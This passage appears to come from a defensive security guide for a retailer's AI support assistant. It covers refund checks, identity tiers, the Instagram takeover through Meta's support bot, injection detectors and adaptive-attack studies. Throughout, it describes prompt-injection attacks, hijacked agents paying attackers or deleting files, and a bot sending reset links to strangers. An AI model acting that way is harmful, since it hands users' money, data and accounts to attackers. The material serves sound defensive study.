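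Kairos therefore has a third option, which is to hold an action while the agent continues. It refuses an action that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from trusted sources and the recipient is allowed to receive the data. It holds most other actions. File changes go into a temporary copy, and an outgoing request waits while the agent receives a stand-in reply. Before a held action can have an outside effect, a second decision-maker examines what has happened since and releases or discards it. Kairos can't hold requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the answer, so it decides those at once.

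The second decision-maker may be a person, but in the tests it was a language model, so held actions depended on a model-based control. That model can't release anything that a rule has refused. When the researchers refused every action that the policy could not approve, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of its tasks. In a separate test, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded when the attacker kept rewriting the injected text. Holding actions also reduces success in long tasks. In tests with attacks on open-ended tasks, the agent kept 90 per cent of its usual success after one held action but only 62 per cent after two or more.

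The argument for waiting is persuasive, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain no attacks whose steps each look legitimate, which is where waiting should help most. Their comparison also combines the delay with the model's judgement, so it doesn't show how much the delay contributes.

The retailer can tell who owns an order as soon as the call arrives, so delaying the refund wouldn't improve the ownership rule. A delay could help when a customer only wants to know where her order is and the assistant refunds it instead. If the refund waited until the end of the chat, she would have time to object. The assistant would then have to tell her that the refund was pending, because saying it had gone through would be entry 8 on the list of prohibited outcomes.

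### Missing rules, wrong rules and weak facts

Code enforces only the rules it is given. In NOMOS's retail test, 40 forbidden changes still got through, and 21 of them broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One of those clauses restricted which cards could receive a refund. The researchers' list of rules for measuring violations also omitted both clauses, and they noticed only after a second model reviewed a sample of calls.

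A rule can also be wrong. One of the four airline checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* was meant to stop incorrect baggage changes, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were correct. Nearly all the improvement came from another check, on cancellations, whose 161 refusals were all correct. That improvement would have hidden the baggage check's errors in a total success rate.

Comparing two sets of rules may not reveal an error they share. NOMOS compiled "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allowed. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so the two sets agreed.

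The facts behind a rule may be true but insufficient. The worst case is a field that the model fills in about itself, such as "customer verified", but facts from better sources can also be insufficient. NOMOS's banking rules counted a payment as requested if the user had paid the recipient before. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to a previous recipient and the rules allowed it. In another test, the system let an agent delete files 1 and 2 on an attacker's instructions because those numbers appeared in the user's message as list numbers. Kairos is similarly weak because it treats an attacker's value the same as an identical value from a trusted source.

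### General tools

Precise rules for tool calls require tools with narrowly defined arguments. A refund call, for example, has two arguments, and code can examine both. A shell is harder to check because it runs any command the agent types, so its single argument can contain a whole program.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command exactly. The second upload leaks the inventory, but a rule that examines only the command's text can't distinguish it from the first. A command that runs a script is even harder to check, because its text may not mention the files and servers that the script uses.

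Tether, built mainly at Google DeepMind, checks what a command does. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records its calls to the operating system. It uses these calls to identify which files the command read, copied or tried to send. It keeps the changes only if the policy permits all of them. When the inventory is copied over the report, the report inherits the label "sensitive", so Tether blocks the second upload.

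In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but also wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs in one set and 5.0 per cent in the other. The scope excluded attacks through databases and background programs whose activity Tether couldn't trace, and attacks that were harmful only because of what the content meant.

The support assistant has no shell, and the simplest protection is not to give it one. A tool that runs any database query the model writes would create similar risks. The retailer could replace such a tool with several narrow ones that each answer one kind of question.

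### What a denial reveals

Refusing a tool call can leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a protected file on an attacker's instructions. The check refuses permission, the agent learns from the refusal that the file exists, and it then emails that fact to the attacker. Provenance tracking may miss the leak because the agent never received any data from the file. By having the agent try many files, an attacker could learn which files the system protects.

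The same could happen with order numbers. If the assistant says "no such order" for 9999 and "that order belongs to another customer" for 4418, a stranger learns that order 4418 exists. The check should return the same message in both cases and put the actual reason in the log. Vague messages may make the check less effective, though. Reddy and colleagues think some of the improvement they measured may have come from the explanations their checks returned. The retailer can resolve most of this conflict by giving reasons, such as "the amount is more than you paid", only for orders that belong to the signed-in customer.

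Chinaei also proposes recording each denial in the provenance graph and treating the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. His system blocked all three attacks he tried, including one of this kind, but he designed them himself and three aren't much evidence. The method can also flag a harmless call just because it follows a denial. Uniform messages are simpler for five narrow tools.

### Legitimate work refused

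NOMOS's rules stopped the attacks in both banking and Slack, a workplace messaging service. They seemed to interfere little with the agent's banking tasks, but in Slack they cut its success rate when there was no attack from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent, which is too low for most companies to keep using it.

Yu and colleagues attribute most of the variation to whether the user named a task's targets or the agent found them by reading. When a user says "pay this bill", the account number appears only in the bill. A rule that allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before will block the payment, whether the bill is real or forged.

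The refund check should avoid most of this problem because the ownership rule doesn't depend on how the assistant found the order number. A customer may say "refund the broken lamp" without giving a number, and the assistant may find number 4417 in her order history. A rule that required her to type the number would refuse this valid request.

### What a reviewer can find on paper

A reviewer who has the policy, the rules and the tool definitions can find many of these faults before anyone runs the system:

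- A prohibited outcome or policy clause has no rule.
- A rule uses a fact that the model can write, or one that proves less than the rule needs.
- A missing fact or an error leads to approval.
- A tool accepts a program, a command or a free-form query.
- Two denial messages differ in a way that reveals another customer's data.
- No sequence of permitted calls can ever satisfy a rule.

The last fault is easy to create. NOMOS's model turned a clause about authenticating users first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that performed it, so no customer could have authenticated. When the researchers switched off the code that catches such faults, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. The code checks each rule separately, so a reviewer still has to look for two rules that block each other.

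Reading a rule is a much less reliable way to judge how much legitimate work it will block. A telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS compiled this into a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue, which is the opposite of the policy's intent, and the rule passed every structural check. The researchers found the error when they replayed recorded conversations and saw that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The retailer can do the same by running past refund requests through `check_refund` before launch and having someone in customer support read the denials.

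## Limiting what unauthenticated users can do

The refund check is only as reliable as the login behind the session. Many visitors to the retailer's chat window haven't logged in, and some of them will still ask the assistant to act on an account. Meta's support assistant carried out requests like these in 2026.

### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could answer questions and act on requests, including resetting passwords. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

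On 1 June, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that hackers claimed to have broken into prominent accounts by asking the assistant to change the linked email address. Accounts taken over around that time included the Obama White House's, which had been dormant since 2017. In one video, an attacker gave the assistant a username and a new email address, and offered to send back the code. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*, the attacker first disguised his location to match the target's, and the assistant sent the verification code to the attacker's address.

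Meta gave its version in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. People locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. According to Meta, a bug in a separate code path meant the system didn't properly check that the address given matched the one on the account, so it sent links to strangers.

Reports therefore differ on what the assistant did. In 404 Media's version it changed the linked address, and in Meta's it sent a reset link to an address that had never been linked. TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw that allowed MetaAI support bot to hand out password* also describes the assistant forwarding reset codes. The video is good evidence of what attackers typed. Meta can see what its servers did, but it has an interest in describing the fault narrowly. The retailer should have a check before the account service saves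 an address, to fix the fault 404 Media describes, and another before anything sends a reset link, to fix the one Meta describes.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list a total of 20,225 people affected by the breach, which is dated 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Meta told Nebraska that its count for that state was an upper bound, because some owners may have been resetting their own passwords. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports the same caveat for the total. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) describes internal documents that give a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

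Meta says that attackers who reset a password still couldn't log in if the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone. The attackers said the same, according to Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026). However, Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that a researcher claims she lost an account that had two-factor authentication on. Meta's version is more likely for most accounts, because the attackers had little reason to understate what they could do.

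On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes. Isaac and Tan report that Meta paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and left its other AI products on.

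### The design fault

Meta's spokesman told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent wasn't the cause. Even if that is true, the design was flawed because it let anyone start an action that hands over control of an account without verifying that they owned it. The code in the video didn't verify ownership, because it proved only that the attacker could read his own email.

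Experts who spoke to Reuters linked the incident to prompt injection (Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). Willison (2026) thinks it hardly qualifies, and blames Meta for letting a chatbot skip through the whole account recovery process. His view is more convincing, because helping people with their accounts was the assistant's job, so the model didn't mistake data for instructions when it acted on such a request. A detector for injected text would probably have let the message through, and a more capable model might have made the same tool call.

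Meta plans to fix the flaw by comparing the address in the request with the one on the account. That will work if every code path makes the comparison, but the original design failed because not every path did. A safer function would accept only the account name and look up the address itself, so attackers could not supply their own address and programmers would not have to remember to add a check.

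### Identity comes from the session

For the retailer, identity must come from the verified session, never from the conversation, and the server, not the model, must fill in the account identifier. The support assistant's email tool already leaves the identifier to the server, since the model supplies only the new address.

The rule excludes even claims that sound like evidence, such as an order number or a date of birth. Anyone who sees the parcel can read the order number printed on it. Meta said the data that intruders could have seen in the Instagram accounts included birth dates and contact details, which a thief could use to answer another company's security questions. Location is even weaker evidence, because an attacker who knows roughly where the target lives can disguise his own location. In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that had stopped a takeover partly by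 detecting a login from a new place. A suspicious location can be a reason to refuse a request, but a familiar one shouldn't count as proof of identity.

Four pieces of ordinary software implement the rule. The first builds the tool list from the session before each model run. An anonymous visitor's model gets only the help-page search, but the services still have to refuse forbidden calls. After Meta announced its fix, users of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had removed only a button and that the server still accepted the requests. Android Authority could not confirm this, and Meta says it removed the code path. A reviewer should still check for this fault.

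The second is per-object authorization, in which the service checks whether this account may use this particular order, as the order service's ownership check already does. The third is a delegated token, a short-lived credential that lets the assistant act for one customer within stated limits. A shared service account would recreate the confused deputy problem. With delegated tokens, the assistant has nothing to pass on in an anonymous session, so the order service refuses its requests even if the tool list was wrong.

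When a customer logs out mid-conversation, the server can withdraw the order tool immediately, but her address and purchases are still in the context, and the next person at a shared computer could ask about them. The application should therefore start a new conversation, with an empty context, whenever the session switches to a different account or no longer has one.

### Step-up authentication and its expiry

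A login from this morning is good enough for reading an order. It's weak evidence for changing an email address, because the customer may have left her laptop open. Step-up authentication asks for fresh proof at that moment:

1. The model calls the email tool with the new address.
2. The account service sees no recent check in the session record, so it refuses the call and asks for one.
3. The application opens a form outside the conversation that displays the new address. The customer confirms with her password or a passkey, a login key stored on her device.
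4. The login system records the time of the check and the change it was for.
5. The account service emails a code to the new address. When she enters the code in the form, the service saves the address and notifies the old one.

Step 3 shows that she holds the account, while step 5 shows that the new address works and that she didn't mistype it. Entry 1 on the retailer's list requires both steps. The attackers in the Instagram video only had to pass a check like step 5.

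Passwords and codes belong in the form because anything typed into the chat enters the context and may then reach the logs and the model supplier. Injected text could also make the assistant ask for these credentials. Customers who get used to typing codes into chat windows will be easier to fool elsewhere.

Proof of identity should be something a person using a borrowed session is unlikely to have. A code sent to the customer's current mailbox proves little if the mailbox is open in another browser tab. A password that the browser fills in automatically has the same weakness, so a passkey that requires a fingerprint is better.

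The raised level then has to expire. Ten minutes is a plausible limit, and the account service should check it when saving the address, since a chat can stay open much longer. But if the customer re-verifies to change her address and the assistant then reads an injected instruction to make a large refund, a time check alone would allow the refund because the session is still at the raised level. If the record limits her approval to one change to one address, the service refuses anything else, and it deletes the record once it has made the change.

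### Capability tiers for the support assistant

A capability tier is the set of tools, data and limits available at a given level of verified identity. The retailer's assistant needs three tiers. The amounts and message counts are invented, and a real shop would base them on its own orders.

| | Anonymous | Signed in | Recently re-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server has established | Nothing about who the visitor is | The session belongs to an account | The account holder approved one named action in the last ten minutes |
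| Tools | Search help pages | Search help pages, read an order, issue a refund, email a transcript | The same, and change email address |
| Data | Public help pages | Public help pages and the account's own orders, without delivery notes | The same as signed in |
| Limits | 20 messages per conversation, within a daily budget for all anonymous chats | 60 messages per conversation; refunds up to $50 a day; transcripts only to the account's confirmed address | One action per check; refunds up to $200, after which staff decide |
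| Memory | Nothing kept for later conversations | Notes attached to the account | The same as signed in, with no note that the check took place |

Re-verification does not give access to additional data because none of the five tools needs any. Memory in the last column does not include the check because the model might rely on a stored note such as "this customer has proved her identity" next month, after the verification has expired.

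The customer with the broken parcel is in the middle column. She has logged in, and the $40 refund she wants on order 4417 can only go back to the card that paid, so the assistant can issue it without another check.

An anonymous visitor can use a download button to save the text of the conversation on their own device. This doesn't involve the mail service, so there's no address to verify.

Guest orders don't fit the table well. A person who bought without an account may reasonably ask where her parcel is, but she has no login to prove the order is hers. The retailer could send a link to the email address on the order, and the link would open only that order. Entry 3 forbids this as written, so the retailer would first have to amend the entry to cover orders with no account.

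### Account recovery

The hard case is an honest customer who can't log in, because both she and a thief impersonating her are unauthenticated users to the server. Account recovery also needs an exception to part of the session rule, because the session contains no account and the user has to name one.

That exception is safe if naming an account doesn't give the user any rights over it. The recovery function accepts the name, finds the address on file and sends a reset link there. The assistant gives the same reply whether or not the account exists, so strangers can't use it to find out who is a customer. Each link expires and works only once. Two-factor authentication stays on after a reset, because it is the customer's last protection if the address check fails. According to Meta, it kept attackers out when that check failed in the incident.

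The retailer's "forgot my password" page already does all this, so the simplest design is for the assistant to link to it. An extra tool would add another path to check and give most customers nothing new.

Meta had a good reason to build an automated agent for account recovery. The ordinary recovery page doesn't help someone whose attacker has already changed the address on file, because the link goes to the attacker. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated agents increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30 per cent last year. The figure is Meta's own and covers a year before the attacks became public, but these recoveries are a real benefit to weigh against the harm, and a blanket ban on automated recovery would lose them.

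For this customer, the retailer can use evidence that predates the theft. If the account service keeps the previous email address for 30 days after a change, it can send that address a notice with a link that reverses the change and locks the account. A thief who controls only the new address can't use the link, but the method fails if the thief also controls the old mailbox.

Some people will have lost access to both their email and their phone. The retailer could give customers recovery codes to print when they open an account, though many will lose those too. It could also impose a waiting period while it notifies every contact on file and lets the account holder object. This would lock an honest customer out for several days, and a thief might still succeed if the account holder were travelling. If neither method works, someone has to examine other evidence or refuse to restore access.

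A shop can refuse requests more often than Instagram can, because a refused customer can open a new account and staff can settle an outstanding order by refunding the original card. An Instagram user can't recreate her followers or her username, and both are valuable to thieves. TechRadar reports that sellers were allegedly asking more than a million dollars for two stolen accounts with short names. A customer who is refused still needs a way to reach a human. People who lost Instagram accounts told 404 Media that they couldn't reach one, and an assistant that can only repeat its refusal leaves an honest customer in the same position.

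### Email and telephone

If the retailer lets the assistant answer email or calls, each channel needs its own proof of identity, because neither comes with a logged-in session. The sender's address on an email is easy to forge unless the receiving server checks it, and even an email sent from the customer's real address may come from someone who has broken into the mailbox. The number shown on an incoming call can also be false, and cheap software can imitate a customer's voice.

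An emailed request should start in the anonymous tier, even when the sender's address matches an account. The assistant can answer general questions and include a login link for anything else. It should ignore the Reply-To address, because a forger can put the customer's address in the From field and his own in Reply-To.

When a customer phones, the retailer can send a login request to her app that describes the action she is approving. This is more secure than having her read out a code sent by text message. A thief can call the retailer pretending to be the customer, call the customer at the same time pretending to be the retailer, and ask her for the code. He may also have persuaded her phone company to move her number to his own SIM card. Once she approves the request, the server links the call to her account and gives it the same tier it would have had in the chat window, until the call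 ends.

### What anonymous visitors can still cause

Visitors limited to one harmless tool can still run up the retailer's bill. The model processes the whole conversation again each time it answers, so if every exchange adds *t* tokens, *n* exchanges require it to process about *tn*(*n* + 1)/2. At 500 tokens per exchange, 20 exchanges come to 105,000 tokens and 100 come to about 2.5 million, so a conversation five times as long uses about 24 times as many tokens. Discounts for repeated text make the increase in cost smaller, but a cap on conversation length is still one of the cheapest controls available to the retailer. It also discourages people from using the chat window as a free general-purpose model.

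A cap per conversation won't stop someone who opens thousands of conversations, so the table includes a daily budget for all anonymous chats combined. An attacker can exhaust that budget and make the assistant unavailable to every other anonymous visitor. The retailer should therefore keep a separate budget for signed-in customers and show anonymous visitors the ordinary help-page search when theirs runs out.

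Anonymous visitors can also send spam in the company's name if any tool, such as an open transcript tool, will email an address they choose. Password resets are a milder problem, since anyone can fill a customer's inbox with genuine reset messages. The retailer should limit reset messages per receiving account. Limits on the sender do little, because an attacker can keep opening new sessions.

The third danger is that the assistant may expose whatever it can read. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a demonstration of this by researchers from the security company Zenity at the DEF CON conference in 2025. They copied the design of a customer service agent that McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making agents, and connected their copy to a test database of customer records. They then sent the copy messages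 that got it to reveal its private knowledge and internal tools and hand over complete records.

No real customer's data leaked, and Microsoft confirmed that the injection no longer works. Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public agents were open to similar attacks, but it sells protection for such systems, so that count needs independent confirmation. The demonstration is still useful to a reviewer because the copy could access complete records on behalf of people it hadn't identified, and blocking one injection doesn't change that access. An agent that could retrieve only a signed-in customer's records could not have disclosed any to an unauthenticated user.

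The retailer should treat everything in the model's context during an anonymous visitor's session as public, including the system prompt and tool descriptions. It should keep unannounced discount codes and managers' direct phone numbers out of that context, no matter how firmly the model is instructed to keep them secret.

Anonymous visitors also get answers about returns, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer for a wrong answer on its public website. The retailer therefore still needs to check what the assistant tells users with a low access tier.

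### Identity checks at the model providers

Companies that supply models also vary what people can do according to who the user is. OpenAI has let people use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, but with stricter content filters and no saved history. In February 2026 it began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which people verify their identity to use its models for security work that the ordinary safeguards may restrict. Isaac and Tan report that Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public in April because of the risk of security exploits, and in June released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version, for general use.

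Verifying identity gives a weaker guarantee here than an ownership check does. An order service can use the account linked to a session to determine whether the person may read order 4417, but verifying that somebody is a particular security engineer doesn't establish whether she will use a model to repair software or to attack it. A verified name does make misuse easier to trace and lets the provider exclude people it has already caught, though a stolen account defeats these protections.

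### Privacy and access

Every identity check burdens honest users. A shop that asks for a passport before discussing returns has to store passports, and a breach of those records would do more damage than most of the outcomes the check prevents. Some people have good reasons to ask a question anonymously, such as how to return a medical product or remove a former partner from a shared account. A design that relies on passkeys stored on a phone also excludes people who share a phone or don't own one that can store a passkey.

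The retailer can avoid much of this by asking for proof of identity only when a tool requires it. Searching the help pages doesn't, so the chat shouldn't open with a login screen. When a visitor asks about an order, the assistant can explain that she has to sign in to see it and let her decide. Re-verifying with a passkey collects no new personal data, but requesting documents does, so the retailer should request them only in the few recovery cases that nothing else can settle.

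Some honest people will still get less than they want. For example, someone who receives a broken gift isn't signed in to the account that paid for it, so the ownership rule denies her a refund even though the money would go back to the buyer. The assistant could offer her a form that reports the damage and has the retailer send the buyer a prewritten message. She can't see the order or add her own text. The buyer can then sign in and request the refund.

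## Using detectors and model judgement as controls

The capability tiers keep delivery notes away from the model, so the assistant can't tell a customer that her parcel is with a neighbour. If customers complain, someone at the retailer may propose letting the model read the notes again, with a detector to catch injected instructions. Wrong answers about returns, entry 5 on the retailer's list, also remain a problem, and no fixed rule can fully check for them. In both cases the reviewer has to decide how much to rely on a control that sometimes fails.

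### Classifiers and the value of an alert

An input classifier scores how closely text resembles an attack before the text reaches the model. An output classifier checks the model's answer for content such as card numbers. The retailer chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Microsoft trained Prompt Shields, its input classifier, on known injection techniques in several languages. Prompt Shields only detects attacks, so the application must block the text or respond in some other way. Security staff can view its alerts alongside their other warnings and connect related ones.

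Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. If 0.1 per cent of a million messages are attacks, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 9 per cent of the alerts are for actual attacks, because harmless messages outnumber attacks by 999 to one. If the retailer blocked everything the classifier flagged, it would turn away almost 10,000 harmless messages to stop 950 attacks, and 50 attacks would still get through.

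A lower false alarm rate helps, but published rates may not hold for the retailer's messages. With a rate of 0.5 per cent, 16 per cent of alerts would be real. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a classifier with that rate, but cautions that such results come from test data that resembles the training data. Delivery notes may be especially difficult, because harmless ones are also instructions, such as "Ignore the bell and leave it with number 12" to a courier.

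Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how detectors perform on unfamiliar data. He gathered 18 collections of attacks and harmless text, trained a detector on all but one, and tested it on the one left out. The chance that the detector scored a random attack above a random harmless text was 99.6 per cent in ordinary testing but 91.2 per cent on unseen collections. The detector had partly learned to recognise which collection a text came from, which helped in ordinary tests because some collections contained only attacks or only harmless text.

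Two ready-made detectors did worse. ProtectAI's caught 8 per cent of indirect injections and flagged 4.2 per cent of harmless text. Deepset's caught 99.8 per cent of attacks but flagged 82.4 per cent of harmless text, so a shop that blocked every message it flagged would turn away most of its customers. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells protection for agents, but the retailer can repeat his test with its own customers' messages.

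*Confidently Wrong* (2026) suggests one reason detectors miss attacks. In a controlled experiment, they responded to harmful-looking content instead of the structure of an injection, so they gave a low score to an instruction inside harmless prose. When a program rewrote real injections as innocuous prose, the detectors missed nearly all of them.

An average accuracy figure can hide these misses. In the example above, the 50 missed attacks are among 989,060 unflagged messages, so a low score is right 99.995 per cent of the time, even if every missed attack gets the lowest possible score. The retailer therefore shouldn't relax any other check when a message scores low.

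### Marking, system prompts and training

Spotlighting has three modes. For a note that reads "Leave with number 12", they work as follows:

| Mode | What the model receives | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | The note between two markers | An attacker who guesses the closing marker can make the rest of the note look trusted, so the markers should be random |
| Datamarking | Leave^with^number^12 | Every word needs a mark, which lengthens the text |
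| Encoding | TGVhdmUgd2l0aCBudW1iZXIgMTI= | The model has to decode the text correctly, and a weaker one may not |

Microsoft says the modes differ in how easy they are to add, how well they prevent injection and how much they interfere with the task.

System prompt rules are even easier to add. Microsoft reports that they have been shown to make indirect injection less likely, so the retailer should keep them as guidance.

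Developers can also train a model to ignore injected instructions. A retailer that rents its model can get this protection by choosing one trained this way. Even a well-trained model is only one layer of defense, and Baracaldo advises against using it to guard itself.

### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the usual tests of these defences had established little. Most of those tests used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods that adapted to each one. A typical automated attack tried many wordings, scored the results and rewrote the most promising ones. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online contest.

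On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting had let through as few as 1 per cent. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had let through 2 per cent. The adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
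| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected set of scenarios, and people collectively succeeded in all of them.

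These rates are probably higher than the retailer would see from ordinary attackers. The researchers assumed ample computing power and gave the automated attack each detector's confidence score, which an attacker writing a delivery note wouldn't see. Prompt Shields wasn't among the twelve defences tested, although it is also a classifier trained on known attacks. But the 76 per cent success rate against MELON shows that an attack can succeed without knowledge of the defence, and combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" component, because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attempts.

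A near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. When a supplier quotes such a rate, the reviewer should find out who carried out the attacks, what they knew about the defence and how many attempts they had.

### Training against an attacker that improves

Nasr and colleagues conclude from earlier work on image models that training on a fixed set of attacks fails. Models become meaningfully resistant only if the attacks keep improving during training, and then only to the kinds of attack used. OpenAI has since trained its models this way, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). It rewards GPT-Red, an attacking model, for causing a failure, and rewards the defending models for resisting the attack and finishing their task.

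GPT-Red succeeded on 84 per cent of unfamiliar scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human attackers had succeeded on only a small share. It also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training included GPT-Red's attacks, failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the last one measures resistance to an attacker the model was trained against.

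In research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### Test results from 2026 and repeated attempts

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. The benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating programs on a screen, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's results from July. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's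 Muse Spark, the best model from another company.

If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The last column below applies the same formula to published single-attempt rates. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

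| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating programs on a screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |

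Repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all assistants are immune and the other half fail 2 per cent of the time. The average is still 1 per cent per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each, an attacker has broken 43 per cent of them instead of 63 per cent. A retailer whose assistant is in the vulnerable half still faces an 87 per cent chance that it will be broken.

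How many times an attacker can try depends on the route. An attacker who uses gift delivery notes has to place an order for each new note, while messages in the chat window are free. Limits on messages and conversations therefore make a model's resistance to attacks more useful.

Results also depend on where the model works. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment but did badly when operating programs on a screen. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a browser test in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic had added safeguards that scanned what the model read and a classifier that reviewed risky actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.7 per cent. With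 only 129 scenarios tested, the true rate with these safeguards could still be about 2 per cent.

These falling rates are the best argument for relying on the model. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts an independent test that provides a counterargument. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Auto Mode, an automatic safety check in Anthropic's coding agent, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. He arranged a website so that the agent's own reasonable steps led it to run his code. Because he gave the agent no harmful instruction, a detector looking for injected instructions would have had little to find.

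SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that independent tests of 15 models from five companies also found that attacks generally succeed more often over several messages than with one. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time with one message and 24.7 per cent over several. Cisco largely tried to get forbidden content from models without added safeguards, so its results don't provide a rate for hijacked refunds, but they suggest that the retailer should test whole conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that Amazon's models resisted attacks better over several messages than with one, so the retailer can't estimate the rate for conversations by scaling up single-message results.

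A high score against direct injection doesn't show that a model will resist instructions hidden in a delivery note either. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness at 99.99 per cent against direct injection but 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, which includes attacks through delivery notes. The model therefore failed about once in every 35 indirect attacks.

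### Asking a model to check its own instructions

The retailer might tell the assistant to consider whether an instruction is genuine before acting on it. Leong (2026) tested this in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, using ten models that could call a tool to delete files. Each model read a stored record containing a false claim of authority to order a deletion. Some trials included an extra instruction to analyse such claims first.

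Leong published the study in August 2026 and withdrew its main interpretation in October. The first version appeared to show GPT-4.1 mini recognising the forgery in almost 99 per cent of trials and deleting the files anyway. But the recognition score came from a keyword search that counted sentences such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim" as recognition. When Leong repeated the experiment and had two other models read the 150 responses, at most one treated the claim as fabricated.

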